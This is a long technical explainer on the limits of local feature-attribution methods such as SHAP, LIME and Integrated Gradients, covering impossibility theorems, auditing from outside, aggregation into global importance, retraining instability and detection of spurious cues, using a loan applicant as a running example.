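Katakam is one of the few researchers to have run the same methods on both synthetic and real data. AGOP-IxG had the highest rank correlation in all three synthetic tasks but came last of five methods under ROAR on an income dataset. The five ROAR scores, measured as area under the accuracy curve, ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401. On credit card default data, LIME came first and gradient times input last, but the scores were again close.

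The methods may have nearly tied because they find similar features in real tables, where a few strong features often dominate. Alternatively, ROAR may be unable to distinguish them, because retrained models make up for a lost column by using correlated columns. ROAR also used attributions averaged over many people, which can hide disagreements about individuals. The near-tie therefore gives no evidence that success on planted data carries over to real tables, though it doesn't show that such success is worthless.

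A failure on planted data is more useful than a success. A method that succeeds there may still fail on real data, because synthetic features are usually independent, unlike most real ones. LIME's failure on products, however, is a reason to avoid fitting a linear model over a wide neighbourhood wherever features are likely to interact, as a short credit history and high utilisation did for one of the applicants above.

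A bank could test SHAP or LIME on its own data by keeping the real applicants' records, with all their correlations, and replacing the repayment outcomes with ones generated by a known formula. It would train its usual kind of model on this data and then check that the model had learned the formula, for example by changing features that the formula ignores, within realistic limits, and confirming that the predictions stay the same. It could then see whether the explanations match the formula.

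## What can be proved about a model from its explanations?

Tests with planted answers show how a method performed on the models researchers trained, while a proof can cover every model of a given kind. That matters most to people like Alice, who receive an explanation but can't run the model themselves. If her SHAP value for savings were zero, she would probably conclude that saving more won't help her.

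Ruishan Liu and colleagues drew the same kind of conclusion in a 2021 paper that used Shapley values to study which patients cancer trials should admit. They took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues cite this case in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) and prove that the definitions of SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not justify the inference.

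### A negative attribution where the output rises

The problem appears even in a model with one feature, such as f(x) = 2x² − x. At x = 1, the output is 1. If the baseline consists of two equally likely values, ±√0.75, they average 0 and both have a square of 0.75, so the baseline prediction is 2·0.75 − 0 = 1.5. By completeness, the only feature receives the whole difference, so its attribution is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

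But the slope at x = 1 is 4·1 − 1 = 3, so raising x raises the output steeply. Anyone who took the negative attribution to mean that raising x lowers the output would be wrong. The attribution is still correct, because the output at 1 is lower than the baseline average. The attribution depends on the model's outputs at ±0.87, while the slope depends on its behavior near 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that, for baselines like this one, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. With n = 2 and the two baseline values above, the signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

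### The impossibility theorem

Models can also share a prediction and an attribution but behave in opposite ways near the input. The input is again x = 1, with the same baseline. Each of the following models returns 0 at that input and is linear for x between 0.9 and 1.1. When x is less than 0.9, the model continues along a line with a different slope.

| Slope between 0.9 and 1.1 | Slope below 0.9 | Baseline prediction | Attribution at x = 1 |
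|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −8/9 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −5/9 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −3 | −2/9 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Near x = 1, the output rises with x in one model, stays flat in another and falls in the third. The attribution is the same because both baseline values lie below 0.9, where we can adjust the slope until the baseline prediction is 0.5 without changing anything near 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this always works. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. They then express the user's problem as a hypothesis test. Suppose Alice wants to know whether her predicted risk rises or falls as her loan gets longer, within some distance δ of its present duration. Her starting hypothesis is that it rises. She sees only the attributions, and she may use any rule to decide, including one that involves chance. Two numbers describe how good her rule is:

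- *Specificity* is the probability that she keeps the hypothesis when the risk does rise.
- *Sensitivity* is the probability that she rejects it when the risk falls.

Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model of each kind on which her rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Any such guess has a specificity of exactly 1 minus its sensitivity. The theorem is that no rule based on the attributions can do better:

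specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The table contains the proof for one feature. The models with slopes 3 and −3 have the same attribution, so any rule based only on the attribution rejects both with the same probability p. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

The theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the axioms for Integrated Gradients. It means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. This property extends the proof to many features, because the constructed model can ignore all but one of them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, so the theorem limits what a user can conclude from their attributions.

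It has two other conditions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and a single distant row of background data is enough for this. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions like those in the table. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't. In a linear model, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline average gives the coefficient exactly, provided that difference isn't zero.

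By Han and colleagues' no free lunch theorem, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood must fail in some other. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is more serious for users because the explanation can fail right next to the input they asked about.

### The same questions for trained networks

To see whether ordinary networks cause the same trouble, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were sets of small images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output, which gave them the correct answers to two questions:

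- *Recourse:* is the output higher on average when the feature goes up or when it goes down?
- *Spurious features:* does the output vary a lot with this feature, by the standard of the top fifth of comparison cases?

They then tried to guess the answers from the attributions alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to chance. The image questions were hard for any method because each concerned a single pixel, which probably has little effect by itself.

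The recourse result depends partly on how the researchers read the attributions. When a feature's attribution exceeded a threshold, they predicted that raising the feature would raise the output. That rule can fail even for a linear model, as with the applicant whose one bankruptcy had a negative SHAP value although it raised her risk. Dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from its baseline would fix this, but the experiment didn't do this.

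This may also be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No input lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the attribution's sign would always match the slope's. The experiment is good evidence against the practice of treating the sign of a SHAP value as advice, but weaker evidence that trained networks resemble the models constructed in the proof.

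### Running the model instead

For very small changes, the plain gradient succeeds where SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish a model that is sensitive to a feature from one that isn't, as long as the change is small enough. How small depends on the model, and the gradient doesn't indicate it. For example, the function x − 0.01·sin(500x) has a slope of −4 at x = 0, but the output stays below its starting value only for increases in x of up to about 0.005. Increasing x by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1.

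Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on nearby inputs instead of using an attribution. Suppose we know that the output never changes by more than 1 per unit of a feature, and we ask whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, because a change of 0.01 takes at least 0.01 units of the feature. One run at a random point in the range therefore has at least a 1/5 chance of finding a difference, and eleven runs have a chance above 90%. If the model ignores the feature, no run will show a difference, so the test gives no false positives.

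The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000. A bank could do that many runs, but an applicant without access to the model can't do any. Their theorem about SHAP still holds when every model in the class obeys a known limit on steepness.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

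Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution can answer a particular question, while Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation narrows the range of possible models at all. Suppose Alice knows that the bank's model belongs to some class, such as decision trees. The prediction she received already rules out every tree that would have predicted something else for her. The explanation is *informative* if also ruling out the trees that would have given her a different explanation leaves a less complex set than the prediction alone does.

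Counting the remaining models wouldn't work, because there are usually infinitely many. Günther and colleagues use *Rademacher complexity*, a standard measure of how well a set of models can fit random labels. Draw n inputs at random, give each a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model g in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average, over many such draws, of

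max over g of (1/n) · Σ labelᵢ · g(xᵢ).

If the set contains a model for every possible pattern of outputs between −1 and 1, the match is always perfect and the complexity is 1. If only one model is left, its good and bad matches cancel out and the complexity is 0.

For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function, so the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. For decision trees of depth three, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient excludes only the trees that split exactly at Alice's values. The remaining trees fit random labels as well as the full set did, so the explanation isn't informative even though it rules out some models.

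| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials; straight lines with tiny wiggles | Functions whose slope and curvature are both limited |
| SHAP (interventional) | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | | Even trees of any depth |
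| Counterfactual, not guaranteed to be the nearest | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the nearest | | Even trees of any depth and all continuous functions |

In the table, the class of differentiable functions and the classes of trees include only models with outputs between −1 and 1.

The result for SHAP holds even though SHAP uses the model's behaviour far from the applicant, because Alice's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. If every feature is continuous, practically nobody else has exactly her income or exactly her savings. A deep enough tree can assign those inputs the outputs that produce her SHAP values, and assign any outputs to all other applicants.

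SHAP is perfectly suited to a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, because it returns the exact value of each function for Alice, relative to that function's average. Günther and colleagues prove that the explanation is still uninformative when the functions can be arbitrarily deep trees, because a function's value at Alice's savings puts no useful limit on its value at anyone else's.

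In real credit data, though, many applicants share the same job category or number of existing loans, so the slices aren't empty. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid, if the data reaches every cell and the sample is large enough. But they also give an example where SHAP becomes uninformative again because two features are always equal, like two copies of the same income. The model can then take any values on combinations that never occur, and those values affect the SHAP attributions without changing the model's output for any real applicant.

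### Adding a region of validity

The explanations that remain informative for every class in the table describe a whole region of inputs. A 100% precise anchor guarantees the same decision for practically everyone who satisfies its rule. The nearest counterfactual guarantees that every closer input gets the same refusal. But an anchor with 95% precision allows exceptions anywhere inside its rule, and a deep tree can place those exceptions to fit any finite sample. Günther and colleagues point out that, in practice, counterfactual software searches for a nearby input but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

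A developer can make a gradient informative in the same way, by also stating how far it holds. In the running example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2², the gradient at (3, 1) is (1, 6). By itself, this puts no limit on the output at (3, 1.1). Suppose the developer also states, correctly, that the gradient changes by at most 7 per unit of input anywhere within 0.1 of the point. Raising x2 by 0.1 must then raise the output by 6·0.1 ± ½·7·0.1², or between 0.565 and 0.635. The actual increase is 0.63.

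Günther and colleagues prove that statements of this kind make gradients informative for all differentiable functions of limited steepness. The recipient still has to trust the statement or have someone check it.

"Informative" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. For a tree of depth K, the proof that SHAP is informative uses at least 2^K sample points, which is 32 for a depth of five. But many lenders use sums of trees, and writing a sum of 100 depth-five trees as a single tree can take a depth of 500. The proof would then need at least 2^500 points, a number with 151 digits. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that measuring *how* informative an explanation is remains to be done.

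Günther and colleagues argue that a local explanation necessarily restricts what the model could be doing on other inputs, because every practical method examines the model on those inputs. They are replying to critics who might object that a local explanation only has to account for one decision and was never meant to reveal the function. An explanation without such restrictions would also give Alice nothing to act on, since any action she takes will change the model's input.

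### Do trained models behave like the counterexamples?

One objection to these theorems is that nobody deploys a model built to make SHAP fail. Training on real data might favour smoother functions, for which attributions could be a good guide. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theory doesn't rule this out, and their experiments can't settle it because of how the researchers interpreted the attributions.

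Other evidence is mixed. The image network that Ghorbani and colleagues tested was far from smooth. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compared SHAP explanations of two breast cancer classifiers of the same type. One was 96% accurate, while the other had learned from random labels. The explanations were hard to tell apart, although neither classifier was designed to make them fail. The comparison was made by eye on one small dataset, but this is the kind of result the theorems would lead us to expect.

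Günther and colleagues cite work on image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, so a model doesn't have to be nearly linear to belong to a class where gradients are informative. A credit model with a dozen features may have even lower curvature. Schwarzschild and colleagues used consensus training to make explanation methods agree, and it also produced networks that were closer to linear and lost little accuracy.

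The reply therefore works only for someone who knows something about the particular model. A developer can measure the model's curvature near an applicant, limit the depth of its trees or run it on nearby inputs. If the results are good, the worst case no longer applies to that model, and the attribution is a fair summary of behaviour the developer has checked. Alice has no such measurements, and she can receive the same notice from a well-behaved model as from one of the counterexamples.

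### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants might try to make up for this by pooling what they have received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many records they would need. Each record contains a person's data, the decision and the explanation, which consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. An anchor has this form. A gradient does too if we treat it as a linear rule that holds within some radius.

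The auditor wants to know how often the explanations are bad. The error of one person's explanation is the share of people in her region for whom the simple rule and the model give different decisions. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 10%, and estimates how many people have explanations whose error exceeds γ.

An explanation can be checked only against other people in the same region. If Alice's anchor covers 1% of applicants, a pool of 1,000 records will contain about ten people who satisfy it. If it covers one applicant in a million, the pool will almost certainly contain nobody but Alice, and no analysis can show whether her explanation is true.

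Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of records an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses. With too few records, every auditing procedure has some model and some set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't avoid this, because in some cases a handful of records from each region contains no information about the answer.

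They also prove that on the order of 1/(λγ²ε²) records are enough, where ε is the relative precision with which the auditor applies the tolerance. With γ and ε both 10% and regions that cover 1% of applicants, that is about a million records. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it gives only the rough scale.

Regions can cover far less than 1% of the population when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model refuses everyone on the middle sphere. For a person on the outer sphere, any linear rule within a ball either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, as in the German Credit data, that is less than one person in a billion. Real applicants don't lie on spheres, and anchors for tables are designed to have wide coverage, so auditing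 may be practical for some explanations of credit decisions, though probably not for explanations of images.

SHAP doesn't fit into this framework because a list of SHAP values includes no region and no rule that could be tested on other people, so a group of applicants would have even less to check. Passing the audit wouldn't prove that an explanation is trustworthy, since a rule can match the decisions in its region and still mislead in some other way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model could check its explanations.

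### When the explainer is the opponent

Outsiders have less need to audit explanations when everyone involved wants the same thing, a context that Bordt and colleagues call cooperative. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get, and so does a company that builds a diagnostic tool with doctors. A loan refusal is an adversarial context because the applicant may use the bank's explanation to challenge the bank.

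Researchers have repeatedly shown that providers can manipulate explanations, but Bordt and colleagues' main argument applies even without outright fraud. A bank has to choose a method, its settings and a comparison group, and there is often no standard for which choice is correct. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant. A bank that sends the one least inconvenient to itself hasn't lied, and an examiner would struggle to argue that it should have sent another.

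Giving the examiner more access helps, but it also makes the explanations unnecessary. She must be able to run the model even to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it. Once she can, Bordt and colleagues argue, she should ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing those for men and women on data she has chosen. With the source code and training data as well, she could confirm that the bank had implemented its explanation method properly, but not that the resulting explanation was the correct one.

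This argument is convincing for discrimination, because discrimination shows up across many decisions and a bank has no reason to reveal it. The argument is less convincing for Alice's own case, because a notice can lead her to a mistake in her file that a fairness test over thousands of applicants would probably miss. An examiner with little time could also use explanations to decide what to test first.

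Bilodeau and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, and Bordt and colleagues all recommend more direct access to the model. Their recommendations aren't fully independent, because Ulrike von Luxburg co-wrote two of these papers, as well as Günther and colleagues' paper. But the arguments rest on different grounds, and the two sets of theorems don't depend on each other.

European law still relies on explanations. When a high-risk AI system plays a role in a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles that person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system, which would be the bank in Alice's case, must provide the explanation, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system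 rules*, a notice from a leasing trade body, confirms that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary. It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed too. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, from another law firm, ties the new dates to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and warns against assuming a blanket extension. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may already apply, although it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local post-hoc explanations could satisfy the Act unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or for the region in which the explanation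 holds.

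## Do local explanations describe the model as a whole?

Alice wants the reasons for one decision, but the bank's risk managers want to know how its model treats everybody. SHAP and LIME explain one prediction at a time, so analysts often combine many local explanations into a global one. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) cites ten scientific papers that do this with SHAP. Researchers typically use the result to rank features and drop those that seem unimportant.

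### Averaging, selecting and clustering

The usual summary is the *mean absolute SHAP value*. An analyst computes SHAP values for many people, drops the signs and averages the results for each feature.

Another option is to show a few well-chosen cases. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a method for choosing them, *submodular pick*, alongside LIME. It scores each feature's overall importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the explanations. It then picks cases one at a time, choosing the case whose explanation adds the most importance from features not yet covered. Someone with time to read ten explanations can then see most of the important features.

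Analysts can also cluster the explanations. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed LRP maps for many images and grouped similar ones, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Each group may correspond to a different strategy of the model. When they applied SpRAy to a network playing Video Pinball, the maps separated phases of the game more clearly than the raw frames did. A person still has to look at each group and interpret it.

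### What an average hides

Take the function f = x1·x2, where each input is 1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The average output is 0, and it stays 0 if we know only one input. SHAP therefore splits every output equally:

| Input (x1, x2) | Output | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
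| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the model x1·x2, each feature's average SHAP value is 0, as if the model used neither feature. The average absolute value is 0.5, which correctly shows that both matter. But each feature also has an average absolute value of 0.5 in the model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, which works quite differently. Raising x1 always raises the output of this second model, but it raises the output of x1·x2 only when x2 is 1.

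A plot of x1's SHAP values against x1 would show the difference. In the additive model, every case with x1 = 1 gets 0.5. In the product, half of these cases get 0.5 and the other half get −0.5. Submodular pick would not reveal this, because one case already covers both features and a second adds no coverage. Someone who saw only the case (1, 1) might conclude that both inputs always raise the output.

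Averages can also hide features that strongly affect the predictions for a few people. Suppose a past bankruptcy adds 0.3 to an applicant's predicted risk, and 1% of applicants have one. The bankruptcy feature's mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.006, so it ranks below a feature that moves everybody's risk by 0.01, which is very misleading for the few applicants with a bankruptcy.

### When local explanations add up to the model

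In a linear model, one SHAP explanation is enough to recover the coefficient of every feature whose value differs from its average. A feature's mean absolute SHAP value over a dataset is the size of its coefficient times its typical distance from its average, so a feature with a small coefficient can still rank high if it varies a lot.

Many local explanations together can describe the whole of an additive model, which sums separate functions of each feature, but a single one can't. If we plot everyone's SHAP values for savings against their savings, the points trace the model's curve for savings, shifted by a constant.

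This match fails when features interact, because two people with the same savings can get different attributions. Correlated features are a further problem because they make the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP differ. According to *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026), methods that explain the same kind of influence disagree only because they handle interactions and dependence between features differently. Without interactions or dependence, the explanations are additive and consistent.

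### A zero for a feature the model uses

A high mean absolute SHAP value means that a feature affects the model's output somewhere, though perhaps only on unrealistic inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a feature may be unsafe to drop even if its SHAP value is zero for every person in the data.

Suppose, for example, that the data contain four equally common inputs, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The model returns x1 when x2 is 0, and −3·x1 otherwise. On the data its output always equals x1, because x1 is 0 whenever x2 isn't.

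To explain the output at (1, 0), SHAP keeps x1 = 1 and fills in x2 from the data. The output is 1 when x2 is 0, which happens half the time, and −3 otherwise, so it averages −1. Adding x1 first lowers the output from 0 to −1, while adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1. These changes cancel, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets all the credit. At (−1, 0) the signs reverse, and x1 again gets 0. At the other two inputs, both features get 0.

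The cancellation relies on inputs such as (1, 1), which never occur. The paper proposes shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that those inputs appear among the explained cases. In the example, this raises x1's mean absolute SHAP value from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is zero after shuffling, the feature has no effect on the model's output for any combination of values that shuffling can produce. A similar guarantee holds for small values and for KernelSHAP, even when KernelSHAP estimates the true Shapley values badly.

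### Features that matter only for other people

SHAP can also credit a feature that plays no part in the model's calculation for the applicant being explained. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the features are independent and the SHAP values are computed exactly. One of its examples has six features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model returns x1 + x2 if x6 is at most 0, and x3 + x4 if x6 is positive.

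For an applicant whose x6 is negative, the model adds x1 and x2 and ignores x3 and x4, but the exact SHAP values are 0.75·x1 for x1 and 0.25·x3 for x3. The value for x3 isn't zero because SHAP adds x3 before x6 in half of all orders. In those orders, it averages over both sides of the switch, and the model uses x3 on the other side. If x1 is 0.2 and x3 is 0.9, their SHAP values are 0.15 and 0.225, so x3 ranks above x1.

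This result is correct for what SHAP measures, because the comparison group includes people on both sides of the switch. x3 would also matter if the bank had recorded this applicant's x6 wrongly. Amoukou and Brunel treat the result as a failure, and it is one for anyone who reads the list as the features that produced her score. LIME can have the same problem when its neighbourhood extends across the switch.

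### Explaining one region at a time

The remedy that Amoukou and Brunel propose, R-LOCO, gives one explanation to a group of people for whom the same features matter:

1. For each person, measure how much worse the prediction gets when a model has to do without a given feature. Repeat this for every feature.
2. Group people whose lists of results are similar.
3. Average the lists in each group and give every member that average as an explanation.

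They tested it on three artificial models that switch between formulas. The table shows what share of the active formula's features each method ranked at the top. Global LOCO averages the lists over the whole population, so everyone gets the same explanation.

| Method | Sums | Sums with curves | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions supplied | 100% | 100% | 94% |
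| Global LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The first column uses the six-feature model above, and its 41% for Shapley values is surprisingly low, since picking two of the five features other than x6 at random would give 40%. With the exact values (0.75·x1 and so on), and with x6 left out of the ranking as in the experiment, about 80% of the top two features should be correct. The experiment may have estimated or ranked the values differently, so its result is weak evidence against exact Shapley values. Algebraically, exact values can still rank the wrong feature first, though less often than the 41% suggests.

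On real diabetes data, masking the features that R-LOCO ranked highest worsened the predictions more than masking those ranked highest by any other method tested. On California housing data, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better after that. Clustering people by their SHAP values did no better than plain SHAP on the diabetes data.

Like ROAR, R-LOCO can overlook a feature that has a copy in the data. It also can't separate the two cases in x1·x2. Leaving out either feature makes the best available prediction 0, so the squared error is 1 for every input and all four inputs have identical lists. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge a nearly identical failure and suggest adding signed errors to the lists. In x1·x2, though, signed errors only separate outputs of 1 from outputs of −1, and each group still contains both values of x1 and x2.

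Herbinger and colleagues instead use a decision tree to divide the population by explicit rules. Their method, GRANITE, looks for splits that make different explanations agree. For the function x1·x2, it can split on x2, which leaves x1 when x2 is 1 and −x1 when x2 is −1. Within each region SHAP gives all the credit to x1, and the two regional explanations together describe the whole function.

In data on hourly bike rentals, the tree split first on whether it was a working day. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and averaging over all days blurs this difference. With up to three levels of splits, disagreement between pairs of methods fell to 2–16% of its original level on data that GRANITE hadn't used to choose the regions.

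GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. In the running example, x1·x2², the slope in x1 is x2², which changes continuously, so dividing the data into a few regions can't make the slope constant within each one. A regional explanation also compares an applicant only with others in her region. If the regions are split by employment, for example, her explanation won't show how much being unemployed counted against her.

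### Measures built to be global

Another approach is to skip local explanations and divide a property of the whole model among the features. *Shapley effects* divide the variance of the model's output. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE, which divides the model's predictive performance. Both use the Shapley formula, but v(S) is now a property of the whole model. For Shapley effects, it is the variance that the features in S explain. For SAGE, it is the accuracy of the model's predictions when they are averaged over the missing features. The SAGE paper reports that its sampling method is orders of magnitude faster than a naive calculation through SHAP values.

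Suppose the true outcome is x1, but the model has learned x1 + 0.5·x2, where x2 is pure noise. As before, both features are 1 or −1 with equal chance.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley effect | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| SAGE, squared error | 1 | −0.25 |

SAGE gives x2 a negative value because using it makes the predictions worse. This is useful to a developer who wants a more accurate model. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses x2 can find out from the other two measures. For x1·x2, all three measures give the features equal importance and don't show that the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other.

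Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, compared these measures on artificial data in which six known features determined the outcome. They resampled the data 100 times and looked at each measure's top six features. With 200 cases of the rarer outcome per feature, Shapley effects and SAGE identified all six most of the time, while mean absolute SHAP values rarely did. Their top-six lists were also more stable, with scores of 0.83 and 0.81 compared with 0.69 for SHAP. With 100 cases of the rarer outcome per feature, none of the measures did well. The comparison with SHAP covered only two datasets, so the advantage may not be general.

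Even a good global measure doesn't always show which features to keep. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms don't guarantee a good subset of features. For instance, if a model spreads its reliance over four copies of income, each copy may rank below a weaker feature that has no copies. Dropping all four for ranking low would remove the most useful information in the data.

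### Rankings that change after retraining

Averaging individual explanations over thousands of people removes much of their noise, but it doesn't remove differences between models. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, repeatedly split tabular datasets into training and test sets, retrained the models and compared their global explanations. To get global explanations from methods such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, they summed the local attributions over the training data. The explanations were often less stable than the predictions. More accurate models didn't have more stable explanations, and no method was consistently the most stable.

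When features are correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. Gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, can exaggerate this effect. If income and another feature contain much the same information, then once the first tree uses one of them, the other can do little to reduce the remaining errors. Retraining with a new random seed can make the model rely on the other feature instead.

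In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show that in an idealised model of boosting, the importance of the leading feature in a correlated pair is 1/(1 − ρ²) times its partner's, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.8 the factor is about 2.8, even though the two features are equally useful. The authors also prove that when two features are interchangeable, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and place every feature above or below every other. This is because one model may rely more on income while an equally good one relies more on income's partner, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other.

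The same preprint reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. This figure calls for caution because it comes from a preprint by independent researchers and depends on how often a pair must swap places to count as unstable. The researchers think the true share is higher, since their survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at their 10% threshold. But models trained on public datasets aren't a random sample of the models that companies use. A computer check of the proofs confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't show that real boosting software satisfies those assumptions.

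Their remedy is to average importance over at least 25 retrained models and report features as tied when they can't be separated. Like the consensus rankings of Laberge and colleagues, the result describes a collection of models, not the one that refused Alice. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* applies a similar idea to one person at a time. It finds a neighbourhood in which behaviour is stable, then measures importance there across all nearly optimal models.

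### Finding a cue the model shouldn't use

Developers often hope that a few local explanations will expose a fault that affects the whole model. This has worked in some famous cases. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier recognised many horses by a source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

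Finding such a cue depends on looking at cases that contain it. If a fifth of the pictures contain the tag, ten randomly chosen pictures have an 89% chance of including at least one that does. If only 1% contain it, the chance is 10%, and a developer would need to look at about 300 pictures to raise it to 95%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that individual heatmaps can't show that a model consistently avoids such cues.

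Clustering helps because a program can go through all the maps. The reproducibility study trained a network on handwritten digits after colouring half of the zeros red. SpRAy divided the zeros into two clear groups, those the network recognised by colour and those it recognised by shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to larger collections by showing the groups on a two-dimensional plot for a person to inspect. A tag or a colour is easy to recognise once the maps are grouped, but a subtler cue may not be.

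Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a misleading cue that nobody suspects. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures from other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to the class trained with the cue. A network counted as normal if the figure was below 10%.

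They then compared attribution maps with a similarity score. By their rule of thumb, a score above 0.75 means that two maps look very alike, while 0.2 to 0.4 means a weak resemblance. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged picture, network that relies on the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
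| Tagged picture, normal network, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged picture, one network against the other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the picture contained the tag, all four methods highlighted it fairly well. They highlighted it only somewhat less when the network ignored it, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores in both rows, which fits the earlier finding that it behaves like an edge detector.

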